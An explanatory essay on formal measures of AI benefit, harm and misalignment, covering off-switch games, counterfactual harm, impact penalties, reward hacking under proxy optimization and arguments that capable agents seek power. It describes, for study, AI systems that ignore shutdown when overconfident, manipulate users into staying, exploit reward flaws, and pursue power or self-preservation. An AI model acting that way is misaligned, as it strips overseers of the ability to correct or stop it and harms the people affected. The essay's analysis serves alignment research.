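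Russell's alternative is to give the machine the job of achieving our objectives, but to leave it uncertain about what they are. It has to learn them from what people say and do. The uncertainty also gives the machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose a robot assigns a 60% chance to its plan being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance to its being worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. But the owner knows whether the plan is good, and will switch the robot off only if it is bad. Letting the owner decide is therefore worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. A robot that was certain of the plan's value would gain nothing by leaving the decision to its owner.

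Researchers call problems of this kind assistance games. Russell reports that a robot that solves one will not leave people worse off on average, under certain assumptions about the robot's starting beliefs. Even a robot that knows nothing about what people want will tend to widen their options.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, point out that such robots may ignore instructions if people make mistakes or if the robot starts with the wrong beliefs. In the example, an owner who makes the wrong choice with probability e reduces the value of the switch to 6 − 10e, so above a 40% error rate the robot does better to ignore it. If the robot started out 99.9% sure that the plan was good, a 1% error rate would be enough for it to ignore the switch. Correction would then fail when it was most needed, with the robot confident in a bad plan.

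### The change in expected human utility

A measure of benefit has to cover machines of any design, including those with fixed objectives. The simplest one compares how well people can expect to fare with the system and without it:

ΔU = E[U | system] − E[U | baseline]

Here U is a utility function for the people affected. The score is negative when the system leaves them worse off. Unlike MEG, it also depends on how much is at stake.

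Carey and Everitt call a system's policy beneficial if expected human utility under it is at least 0, where 0 is a neutral level. The zero point of a utility function is arbitrary, so choosing what counts as 0 sets the baseline.

To calculate the score, researchers need a utility function and the probabilities of the outcomes with and without the system. They can do this before the system acts. For something like a medicine, they can also estimate the score from a randomized trial by comparing the average results of two groups. Nobody can run a trial on a system that might cause a global catastrophe, so researchers have to estimate its score from a model of what would happen.

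Sometimes it is possible to guarantee a score of at least 0 without writing down what people want. Carey and Everitt imagine a very capable chatbot trained to maximize the time a person spends talking to it. It might manipulate the user into staying, or open a new window after the user tries to leave. They prove that such a system is beneficial if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** it shuts down whenever the user asks.
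- **Vigilance:** it makes sure that the user asks whenever carrying on would be worse, on average, than shutting down.
- **Caution:** shutting it down would leave the user at or above the neutral level on average.

Whenever continuing would be worse than shutting down, the user asks the system to stop, and it does. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The system therefore does at least as well as one that always shuts down, which, by caution, scores at least 0. Without the third condition, the system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

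With this guarantee, the difficulty lies in meeting the second condition, because users may not recognize when a system more capable than they are can be expected to do more harm than good. The guarantee also covers only the net result. Carey and Everitt note that a system could cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power, and still satisfy the guarantee.

### Counterfactual harm

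Doctors do not treat good and bad effects as interchangeable in this way. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of the people who get it if they go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, so if patients care only about survival, both raise expected utility by 0.3. Doctors would still prefer treatment 1. Of every 100 patients, on average:

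| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover, and would have recovered untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |

The last row is the harm. Richens and colleagues define it by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action, here no treatment:

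h(a, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) · max{0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)}

In this formula, a is the action taken, y is the actual outcome, ā is the default action, and y* ranges over the outcomes that ā might have had instead. The "max" keeps losses and drops gains. If a patient dies after treatment 2, there is an even chance that they would have recovered untreated, so the harm is 0.5. Since 20% of patients given treatment 2 die, its expected harm is 0.1, compared with 0 for treatment 1.

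Richens and colleagues define benefit the same way with the signs reversed, and prove that benefit minus harm always equals the change in expected utility. This change is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2). Someone who wants to count harm more heavily can subtract λ times the harm from the utility, and any positive λ favours treatment 1.

Avoiding harm is different from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that maximizes expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 one. An assistant that penalizes variance never makes the trade, because it treats the market's ups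 and downs as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalizes harm makes the trade if λ is above about 12. Below that, it also multiplies the investment by 20.

Richens and colleagues also applied the measure to trial data on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. According to their model, a dose slightly below the most effective one would cut expected harm by 90% and the improvement in symptoms by only 2%.

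Expected harm can be calculated before anyone acts, but it requires more knowledge than expected utility does. The table assumes that the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would have recovered untreated. If everyone with the allergy would have died anyway, treatment 2 would cause no harm. If they would all have recovered, the harm would be 0.2. A trial would show an 80% recovery rate in every case and couldn't distinguish between them, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. The calculation therefore needs a causal model of why patients recover or die. Without one, trial data still give an upper limit, since the share of patients harmed can't exceed the share who die when treated or the share who recover when untreated. That limit is 0.2 for both treatments. Using it avoids underestimating harm, but makes treatment 1 look as harmful as treatment 2.

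Because of this gap in the data, an AI that learns only from actions and their outcomes can't tell a world where treatment 2 is harmless from one where it kills people who would have lived. The same gap underlies a theorem by Richens and colleagues, which shows that for any objective based only on actions and outcomes, there is some change in the environment after which pursuing it causes needless harm. Neither retraining the AI in the new environment nor adding human feedback to the objective helps. The theorem does not show that such changes are common.

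Scoring a system also requires choosing a default action, and the score can depend entirely on that choice. Suppose a patient dies untreated. For a doctor whose guidelines required treatment 1, the natural default is treatment 1, and the expected harm of doing nothing is 0.3. For a passer-by with no duty to help, the default is doing nothing, and the harm is 0. Sander Beckers and colleagues have proposed a definition of harm that compares an action with every alternative. By that definition, even treatment 1 is harmful, because 16 of every 100 patients would die under it but survive with treatment 2.

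What other people would have done matters too. Suppose Eve is about to rob Bob of $2, but Alice robs him of $1 first and Eve leaves him alone. Bob ends up a dollar better off than if Alice had done nothing, so her total harm is zero. Richens and colleagues can also calculate the direct harm, which holds Eve's behaviour fixed and comes to $1. An AI company could similarly excuse a harmful release by arguing that a rival was about to release something worse.

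### Changes in what people can get

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, begins with what makes something a big deal. A traffic jam matters a great deal to commuters who are running late and hardly at all to anyone else, so "impact is in the eye of the beholder", as Turner puts it in *Deducing Impact* (2019). On this account, an event has an impact on a person to the extent that it changes how well they can get what they want:

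impact on a person with goal g = V_g(with the event) − V_g(without it)

V_g is how well a person can expect to do at goal g if they pursue it as best they can. A change in V_g can differ from the change in the person's expected utility. Suppose an AI empties the savings account of someone who was going to lose the money at a casino that evening. Their expected utility is unchanged, but V_g falls for goals the money could have helped them achieve.

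Turner illustrates two kinds of impact with a planet of robots that care only about collecting pebbles. If every pebble turned to obsidian, it would be a catastrophe for the robots but would matter little to most humans. Turner calls this value impact. If an asteroid struck Earth, it would be a disaster for any human or robot living there, since even the robots must survive to collect pebbles. Turner calls this objective impact. It still depends on where someone is, but hardly at all on what they want. Objective impact can also be good, as when someone receives money.

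How much an evaluator needs to know about people's preferences depends on the kind of harm. An AI that kills people or takes their resources leaves them less able to achieve almost any goal, so an evaluator can count it as dangerous without first determining what they value. But if an AI destroys something only a few people care about, the evaluator won't notice the harm unless someone has asked those people what they value.

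Readers of *Attainable Utility Theory*, the next essay in Turner's series, tested the account on odd cases. A taxi driver's plans change completely when a passenger names a destination, but Turner would say there is no impact if the driver doesn't mind where they go. Another reader thought the destruction of a distant planet would still feel like a big deal even if its joys and sufferings cancelled out, but Turner disagreed. When one reader worried that the claim was a tautology, Turner accepted that it was, but replied that earlier work on AI side effects had overlooked it by focusing on physical changes such as broken vases. This defence is fair, because rearranging stars that nobody can reach would be an enormous physical change but would endanger no one.

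To calculate this kind of impact in advance, an evaluator would have to know a person's goal, what they can do, and how the AI would respond. Turner's method for training AI, attainable utility preservation, avoids most of this by using the robot's abilities in place of the person's. It penalizes a robot for changing its own ability to achieve randomly chosen goals, compared with doing nothing. In one experiment, a robot could push a box into a corner, where it would be stuck for good, or take a slightly longer path around it. The penalty made the robot take the longer path. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner explained that a robot's options are much easier to specify than a human's. If people can still correct the robot, and it can still do what they really want, they have not lost too much. The substitution isn't exact, though, since a robot may be able to do things that its owner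 can't.

"Doing nothing" can also mean more than one thing. Turner's method compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, described a robot that opens a door to leave a house, letting in wind that will break a vase unless the robot closes the door. The method would penalize the robot for closing it, because the vase would break if the robot did nothing. If the method instead compared actions with a world in which the robot had never acted, a robot that had cured cancer could reduce its penalty by killing as many people as the disease would have. Turner had no clean solution, and had also become less hopeful about the method as a safeguard for very capable AI. Even if developers could limit an AI's impact, Turner expected competition to push them to set the limit too high.

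### Power over many possible goals

The goals in Turner's experiments were random because nobody had to know the right one. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, use many possible goals too, but measure what people can do instead of what the robot can do. They avoid guessing people's actual goals, which change and are hard to infer. A person's power is

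W = log₂ Σ_g V(g)^ζ

Each goal g is a set of outcomes that someone might want, and V(g) is the chance that the person would bring one of them about if they tried. This chance allows for the person's mistakes and habits, for what they know, and for how others behave. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more than gambles. With four possible outcomes and ζ set to 2, the scores are:

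| Situation | Chance of each outcome if the person aims for it | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice of all four | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 bits |
| Free choice of two | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 bit |
| Choice between two coin tosses | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 0 bits |
| One outcome, whatever the person does | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 bits |
| A random outcome, whatever the person does | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | −2 bits |

Unlike the bits in Yudkowsky's formula, these measure how much choice a person has.

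Heitzig and Potham combine different people's scores with a formula that penalizes inequality. If two people can each choose freely among four outcomes, they have 2 bits each. If one then gains four options and the other loses two, they have 3 bits and 1 bit. The total is still 4 bits, but the combined score is lower because the formula gives the most weight to a person's last few options.

The power score has no built-in baseline, but an evaluator can compare scores with and without an AI. The evaluator can compute the score in advance from a model of the world that includes how people make decisions, although such a model would be very hard to build for anything like real life. The evaluator must also list the possible goals, and the list affects the score. Heitzig and Potham advise against treating each individual state of the world as a goal, partly because describing the world in more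 detail would then change the results.

A person's power can fall even as their welfare rises. If an AI gave someone exactly the life they would have chosen and closed off the other three, their expected utility might rise and Turner's measure would show a positive impact, but their power would fall from 2 bits to 0. Whether this is a fault in the power score depends on how sure anyone can be about what that person wants now and will still want in ten years. Heitzig and Potham propose that an AI increase the score, though not maximize it at all costs. They think this might be safer than having the AI pursue human utility directly.

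### Outcomes or optimization

An earthquake that flattens a city scores very badly on all these measures, even though it isn't optimizing anything. A critic could say that the measures describe outcomes and don't measure optimization at all.

Yudkowsky's formula also describes outcomes. It has no term for what the system was aiming at, so we can rank the outcomes by our own preferences. Carey and Everitt also see a practical advantage in definitions based on behaviour and its consequences. Researchers usually define corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, partly by what the AI attempts. For example, they may require that it not attempt to deceive its programmers. A tester can ask a system to shut down and see whether it does, but may need access to its internals or a theory of how it works to tell what it is attempting.

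Some of these measures do detect steering. An optimizer, unlike an earthquake, responds to obstacles. Building stronger houses raises people's chance of living safely because earthquakes don't adapt, but if a machine works around every precaution, that chance stays low whatever people try. Turner's measure and the power score both depend on how well people would do if they pursued a goal while the system responded, so a system that resists them gets a worse score than one that merely does damage. Neither measure requires anyone to specify the system's own goal.

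The critic still has a point, because calculating any of these scores in advance requires predicting what the system will do. In situations where nobody has tested the system, as with the delivery robot and the locked door, knowing its goals may give the best prediction.

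## How success by one ranking becomes failure by another

Knowing a system's goals helps people predict what outcome it will pursue, but they also need to know whether they want that outcome. This suggests a third position, in which misalignment is a relation between the system's ranking and ours, and a score by either ranking alone is not enough.

### One outcome on three rankings

The following example, an original calculation and not a published result, shows what each score misses. Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes, all equally likely without optimization, and a system brings about the one it ranks first. This one-in-1,024 result scores 10 bits by the system's own ranking.

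People can score the same outcome by their own ranking. They can also add up the baseline probabilities of that outcome and every other outcome they rank no higher. The total is the probability of doing at least this badly by luck.

| People's ranking | System's own score | People's score, counting up | People's score, counting down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the system's | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 bits |
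| Unrelated to it | 10 bits | 1.44 bits on average | 1.44 bits on average |
| The reverse of it | 10 bits | 0 bits | 10 bits |

If the rankings are unrelated, the outcome the system ranks highest could fall anywhere in people's ranking. Its expected score by people's ranking is therefore the same as that of an outcome drawn at random.

The system scores 10 bits by its own goals in every row, which shows that it is powerful but not whether anyone should worry. The score based on people's preferences is also incomplete. An outcome in the middle of their ranking could come from a powerful optimizer with unrelated goals or from no optimizer at all, and only the optimizer could work around people's precautions.

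The machine is the same in every row, so misalignment can't be a property of the machine alone. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to groups of people and machines. It defines misalignment as the probability that two randomly chosen agents have incompatible goals. This probability is calculated separately for each "problem area", so two agents can be aligned on one matter and misaligned on another.

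But this score doesn't account for power. Nine people who share a goal and one machine with an incompatible goal have a misalignment of 0.2. Ten people split evenly between two incompatible goals have a misalignment of 0.56. If the machine is far more capable than the people, the people in the first group are in more danger despite the lower score.

### A baseline near the world we live in

Now suppose that people find 8 of the 1,024 outcomes acceptable and the other 1,016 equally bad, and the system brings about one of the bad ones. Counting up, this catastrophe scores 0 bits, because every outcome is at least as good. Counting down, it scores only −log₂(1,016/1,024), or about 0.011 bits, because almost all the possible outcomes are equally bad.

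The same thing would happen with a realistic list of outcomes. Very few arrangements of the Earth's atoms contain living people, so if every arrangement is equally likely, human extinction is by far the most probable result.

A better baseline reflects what would probably happen without the system. Suppose the bad outcomes have a combined probability of 1%. The same catastrophe now scores −log₂(0.01), or 6.64 bits, downwards. If the bad outcomes are all equally likely, the system's score by its own ranking also rises, from 10 bits to 16.6, because the outcome it achieved is much less likely under this baseline. An acceptable outcome scores only 0.0145 bits upwards, since people would probably have had one without the system.

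*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also defines catastrophe by comparison with the present. A robot that acts at random, knowing nothing about the world or its designer's wishes, will probably fall over and lie there, leaving the world about as good as it was. But a superintelligent robot that pursues a randomly chosen goal will do everything it can to reach some arbitrary state, which may look nothing like the world as we know it. In the paper, a result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set somewhere between how good the world would be in these two cases.

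The middle row of the table looks too mild because it compares the optimizer with a random draw from all conceivable outcomes. An optimizer with unrelated goals does no worse for people than such a draw, but in the example 99.2% of conceivable outcomes are bad. If nobody builds the system, the chance of a bad outcome is 1%.

Finding the right baseline isn't easy. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 essay about ways to improve Yudkowsky's formula, argued that it is nearly the whole problem. Getting a taco is harder in a desert than in Berkeley, and the score is meaningless until someone works out how much harder. For catastrophes, a rough estimate may be enough, since doubling the chance of a bad outcome from 1% to 2% lowers the score by only one bit.

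### The size of a loss

Even with a good baseline, the catastrophe scores 6.64 bits whether the bad outcomes are cancelled holidays or human extinction.

*Optimisation Measures*, a sequel to that essay, proves that the average score can even improve while people become worse off. Suppose again that all 1,024 outcomes are equally likely at baseline, and that people rank them without ties. A system tosses a coin and brings about either people's best outcome or their worst. It averages 5 bits upwards, well above the 1.44 bits of a random draw. Yet nobody should want this system if the worst outcome is extinction and the best is only slightly better than ordinary life.

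Using a utility function in the formula brings other problems. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried measuring each outcome's utility relative to that of the worst outcome. Adding a bad enough outcome to the list can then push a score towards zero, even if that outcome has no chance of happening.

*Optimisation Measures* reports another proposal, by the researcher Scott Garrabrant, which scores an improvement by the smallest shift in the probabilities of outcomes that would have done at least as much good. The essay suggests two ways to extend this to harm. One uses the smallest shift that would do at least as much damage, and the other uses the smallest shift that would restore things to a state as good as before. The two can differ greatly, since a vase knocked over with a nudge takes hours to repair. Counting bits downwards resembles the first method, so it underrates harm that is easy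 to cause and hard to undo.

### One disagreement can be enough

A system's favourite outcome can be the worst one for people even when the two rankings agree almost everywhere. Suppose people rank the 1,024 outcomes exactly as the system does, except that they put its favourite last. The rankings then agree on 99.8% of all pairs. If the system can only achieve its second choice, it scores 9 bits and people get the outcome they like most. If it becomes one bit more powerful, it achieves its first choice, which is the outcome people ranked last.

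Designers who give a system a proxy risk having it succeed by the proxy but fail by the true objective. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and the true objective "hackable" if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room equally. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, the proxy ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, but the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one.

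If the owner rewards the robot for cleaning the attic and for cleaning the bedroom, no fixed plan earns more reward than another while cleaning fewer rooms. Such reversals become possible once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns a reward of 1, while a 90% chance of cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen earns 0.9 on average. The owner prefers the second option because it cleans 1.8 rooms on average. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system may use any random policy, a proxy avoids such reversals, or is "unhackable", only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two ranks all policies equally.

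A hackable proxy may do no harm. A robot with plenty of time might clean the whole house even though its reward depends only on the attic. The owner loses out when cleaning the attic takes time needed for cleaning the kitchen.

### Omitted attributes and shared resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, build a model around this kind of competition. It describes the world by L attributes, such as the cleanliness of each room, and makes the following assumptions:

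- People's utility, U, is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. The function C represents the use of resources. It is continuous and also rises with every attribute, so having more of one thing eventually means having less of another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The proxy is continuous and rises with each attribute it includes, but it includes fewer than L of them.
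- The robot keeps improving the proxy until it reaches the highest feasible value, or comes as close as it likes.

Their first theorem shows that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes.

This might not be bad for people, because the included attributes could be worth the sacrifice. The second theorem gives a condition under which the sacrifice can lower utility by any amount. For every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must be compact, meaning that it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must either violate the constraint C(s) ≤ 0 or bring utility below u.

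Given this compactness condition, the robot will drive utility to any level u or below, however low u is and whichever attributes the proxy omits, provided that the lowest possible value of an omitted attribute is low enough. The proof starts from the feasible state that has the highest proxy score among those with utility of at least u. The robot can beat that score by cutting the omitted attribute further, and any state with a higher score must have utility below u. Conversely, if the condition fails, the guarantee fails for some proxy.

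Given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the condition, as long as the utility gained from each extra unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute increases.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and quality, which are easier to measure. Suppose, for illustration, that those two start at 1 each, the other two start at 7 each, and nothing can fall below 0. If the system treats the attributes in each pair alike, its progress looks like this:

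| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.81 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The first gains in the proxy also raise true utility. Later gains come with increasing losses of true utility, and the last 0.14-point gain comes with a loss of 1.86 points. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

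In the model, attributes only compete with each other. In reality, miserable users might leave, which would reduce ad revenue. A system that needed happy users to make money would have a reason to protect their well-being even if its proxy didn't include it, but only for as long as the system needed those users.

### Criticism of the compactness condition

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is the wrong condition. His example has two attributes, such as happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, resources limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ to 20, and neither attribute can fall below 0. The proxy is x alone, so a robot that maximizes it ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty.

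True utility falls from 6 to 4.25 for someone who starts with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 for someone who starts with 2 of each. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it is too weak to show that the proxy does harm. The second person gains because beauty has a lower limit. If beauty could fall to −10, the robot would lower it that far, and true utility would end at about −5.7.

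Neth also finds the condition too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. If the minimum utility is 0, every feasible state has a utility of at least 0. The set of feasible states is unbounded, since the condition ignores the attributes' lower limits, so it isn't compact and the condition fails. Yet proxies can clearly do harm even when utility has a lower bound. Neth shows this by compressing the example's utilities into the range from 0 to 1 without changing their order. The robot's behavior and people's preferences stay the same, but the condition no longer holds.

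Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that, in every feasible state where true utility is highest, some omitted attribute is above its minimum. If so, maximizing the proxy never gives people the best feasible result, though it may still improve on what they have. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and that every feasible state with it at its minimum is worse than today's. If so, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now. In the example, Actual Balance holds for the person who starts with 3 of each attribute and fails for the one who starts with 2.

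These conditions also require less information about what people want than compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which feasible states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on a preference ordering, whereas compactness depends on the utilities themselves.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the first theorem already shows that the omitted attributes end up at their minimum. But it turns the dispute into a question people can try to answer, which is whether the proxy omits anything whose complete loss would outweigh any possible gain in the proxy. The answer is clearly yes if the proxy omits human survival.

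Calculating how much people lose still requires a utility function. Neth defines ideal proxy loss as the shortfall from the best feasible state, and actual proxy loss as the shortfall from the present state. For the content recommender, the ideal loss is 5.86 and the actual loss is 1.86. Discovering and maximizing true utility would be worthwhile if the effort itself reduced utility by less than 5.86.

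### Where more optimization still helps

The recommender increased true utility until all four attributes reached 5. At the start, a unit of resources put into revenue or quality added seven times as much utility as one put into diversity or well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy made up of the attributes with the highest returns improves true utility, at least for small changes, if the robot doesn't waste resources. People can then update the proxy as the returns change.

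They could also forbid the robot to change anything the proxy omits. Every gain would then be real if the proxy matched how people value the included attributes. But in the recommender example, the robot could achieve nothing, because the starting state already uses all the resources. Combining the two methods works better. The process eventually reaches the best feasible state if the proxy always contains the attributes with the highest and lowest returns and the robot holds the others fixed.

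Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, and that people use proxies because they can't do so. A more modest plan is to stop the system when things start to get worse, but people may notice the damage late or misjudge its cause. The plan also works only if the system lets them switch it off.

Limiting the pressure on a proxy can help even when its favourite outcome is bad. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model has three possible responses to a prompt. The first two each have a 49% chance, and their true acceptability is 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a 2% chance and an acceptability of 0.4, but it exploits a flaw in the reward. The rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst response gets the highest one. Applying a Boltzmann rule, which shifts probability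 towards responses with higher rewards, produces these results (an original calculation from the paper's figures):

| Optimizing power | Chance of the worst response | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 30 | 7% | 0.86 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.55 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0.40 |

Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result called Goldilocks' Law. Unless the starting policies are all equally good, some proxy and some level of pressure will improve on the starting point, no matter how few bits of information designers can convey about what they want. The theorem doesn't identify that level. In the table, the average reward keeps rising from top to bottom, so someone who watched only the reward couldn't tell when to stop.

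For some proxies, there is no need to stop optimizing. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat a proxy as true utility plus an error. They model optimization as choosing at random among the options whose proxy score is above a threshold, and then raise the threshold. If the errors are independent of true utility and very large ones are extremely rare, the average true utility of the chosen options rises without limit, provided that utility has no upper bound. If very large errors are common enough, the highest scores come almost entirely from error, and the chosen options end up no better on average than unselected ones, much as in the middle row of the first table.

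*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows the proxy's error to depend on true utility. When both follow bell curves and utility varies more than the error, optimizing the proxy keeps increasing true utility. For example, if the two are independent and utility has four times the variance of the error, about 80% of a very high proxy score comes from true utility. But in another case, large errors tend to occur where true utility is low, and optimizing the proxy drives true utility to its minimum.

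Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, programs that score a language model's responses during training. Very high scores seemed to be rare, which suggests that very large errors are rare too. But they think the errors probably depend on true utility, so their reassuring theorem may not apply.

Designers might instead try to make the proxy accurate enough to withstand unlimited optimization. Marklund and colleagues calculate a minimum for how much information this takes:

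bits needed ≥ D(v ‖ w) / p

Here v is the lowest safe level of value, and w is roughly the value people would get from a machine with an arbitrary goal. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. The last term, p, is a capable agent's best chance of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If v is 0.5, w is 0.001 and p is one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is far less than the data used to train a language model.

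Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be too large to meet. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the AI would need millions or billions of alternatives in case the first was out of reach. But their main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Human preferences are more regular, since someone who doesn't want to be poisoned on Monday won't want to be poisoned on Tuesday either. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which similar outcomes have the same value, and argue that the requirement would probably still be enormous, because a whole group of similar outcomes may be out of reach at once.

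## Which arguments for AI risk need a system with its own goals

Many arguments for AI risk, including the one about proxies, start from something a system is trying to achieve, but some would stand even if no machine ever had a goal.

All the arguments rely on human preferences in their last step, which is to judge the outcome bad. A forecast that a machine will turn the solar system into paperclips is a warning only because people want to survive and want the solar system to contain other things. The arguments differ in how the machine brings about the bad outcome.

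### Power as a means to other ends

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with other goals, as people pursue money. Some instrumental goals help with almost any other goal. A robot can't fetch coffee or make paperclips after someone has switched it off, so a robot with either goal has a reason to stay on. Researchers call such goals convergent, and many researchers think power is one.

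Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sets out the route from there to catastrophe. It has roughly four premises:

1. Some future AI systems will have goals and will be good at choosing means to achieve them.
2. Power helps with most possible goals, so most such systems will tend to seek it.
3. Before releasing a system, its developers can't be very confident that training has removed this tendency.
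4. A highly capable system that seeks power could be catastrophic for people.

The first two premises concern only the system's goals. The third concerns whether those goals match the ones its developers wanted. It relies partly on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that great intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare. The fourth depends on human preferences, because people might object to losing power, to what the system does with it, or to the steps the system takes to get it, such as killing anyone who could interfere.

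The argument doesn't require knowing which goal the system has, so its second premise must hold for goals in general. Tarsney tries to prove a version of that premise.

In the proof, an agent faces a series of choices and chance events that lead to final outcomes. Each plan assigns a probability to every outcome, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney represents ignorance about goals with a "random agent", which maximizes the expected value of a randomly drawn utility function. The draw favours no outcome over any other and gives every range of utility functions some chance. It has zero probability of producing indifference between all outcomes, since Tarsney doesn't count an indifferent system as an agent. The proof therefore assumes that the system has goals and can't show that any real system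 does.

Now offer the random agent a choice between two situations. How often it picks the more powerful one depends on what "a wider range" means:

| One situation gives more power than another if | How often a random agent picks it |
|---|---|
| It offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones | More than half the time |
| It extends the range of lotteries in every direction | Always |
| It offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones, once the outcomes are relabelled | At least half the time |
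| It extends the range in every direction, once the outcomes are relabelled | More than half the time |

To illustrate the first row, suppose one situation lets the agent bring about A or B, and another lets it bring about A, B or C. An agent that likes C best picks the second. Any other agent gains nothing from the extra option, so it picks between the two situations at random. If no outcomes tie, C is the favourite one time in three, and the agent picks the second situation with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

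For the second row, suppose an agent can make any one of three outcomes 50% likely, leaving the other two at 25% each. If it could instead make its chosen outcome 80% likely, leaving the others at 10% each, it would be better off whatever it wanted, as long as it cared which outcome occurred. More money or computing power might have roughly this effect.

Relabelling lets us compare situations that offer different options. Choosing between B and C gives more power than being stuck with A, because swapping the labels A and B turns the single option into one of the two.

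### What rationality leaves open

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them. Gallow warns that it is easy to make power a convergent goal by definition. If "power" means the ability to achieve your ends without sacrificing anything, then it is useful, but we can't infer from that how an AI will behave.

Tarsney accepts that the first results are elementary but thinks they still matter. They imply that an agent may risk a bad outcome for the chance of a more powerful position. They also cover the familiar cases of survival and free information. A destroyed agent is left with one lottery, and it could have had much the same one by surviving and doing nothing, so survival doesn't reduce its options. Free information doesn't reduce them either, since the agent can ignore it.

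Real choices are rarely this clean, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one a random agent is likelier to choose. With four outcomes, for example, an agent might have to choose between ruling one of them out, which leaves the other three equally likely, and making one of them 50% likely, which leaves the others at one in six each. Its expected utility depends on how easily it is pleased:

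| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The first agent wants protection from the worst outcome, and the second wants a better chance of the best. An observer who doesn't know which kind of agent is more common can't predict the choice, however rational the agent is. This supports the sceptics' point that instrumental goals don't follow from rationality alone. These goals also depend on what agents want and what they must give up for each option. The philosopher David Thorstad has made related criticisms of earlier theorems about power, which assumed that an agent maximizes a stream of rewards. According to Tarsney, both Gallow and Thorstad argue mainly that the case for expecting power-seeking is incomplete, and neither claims to have refuted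 it.

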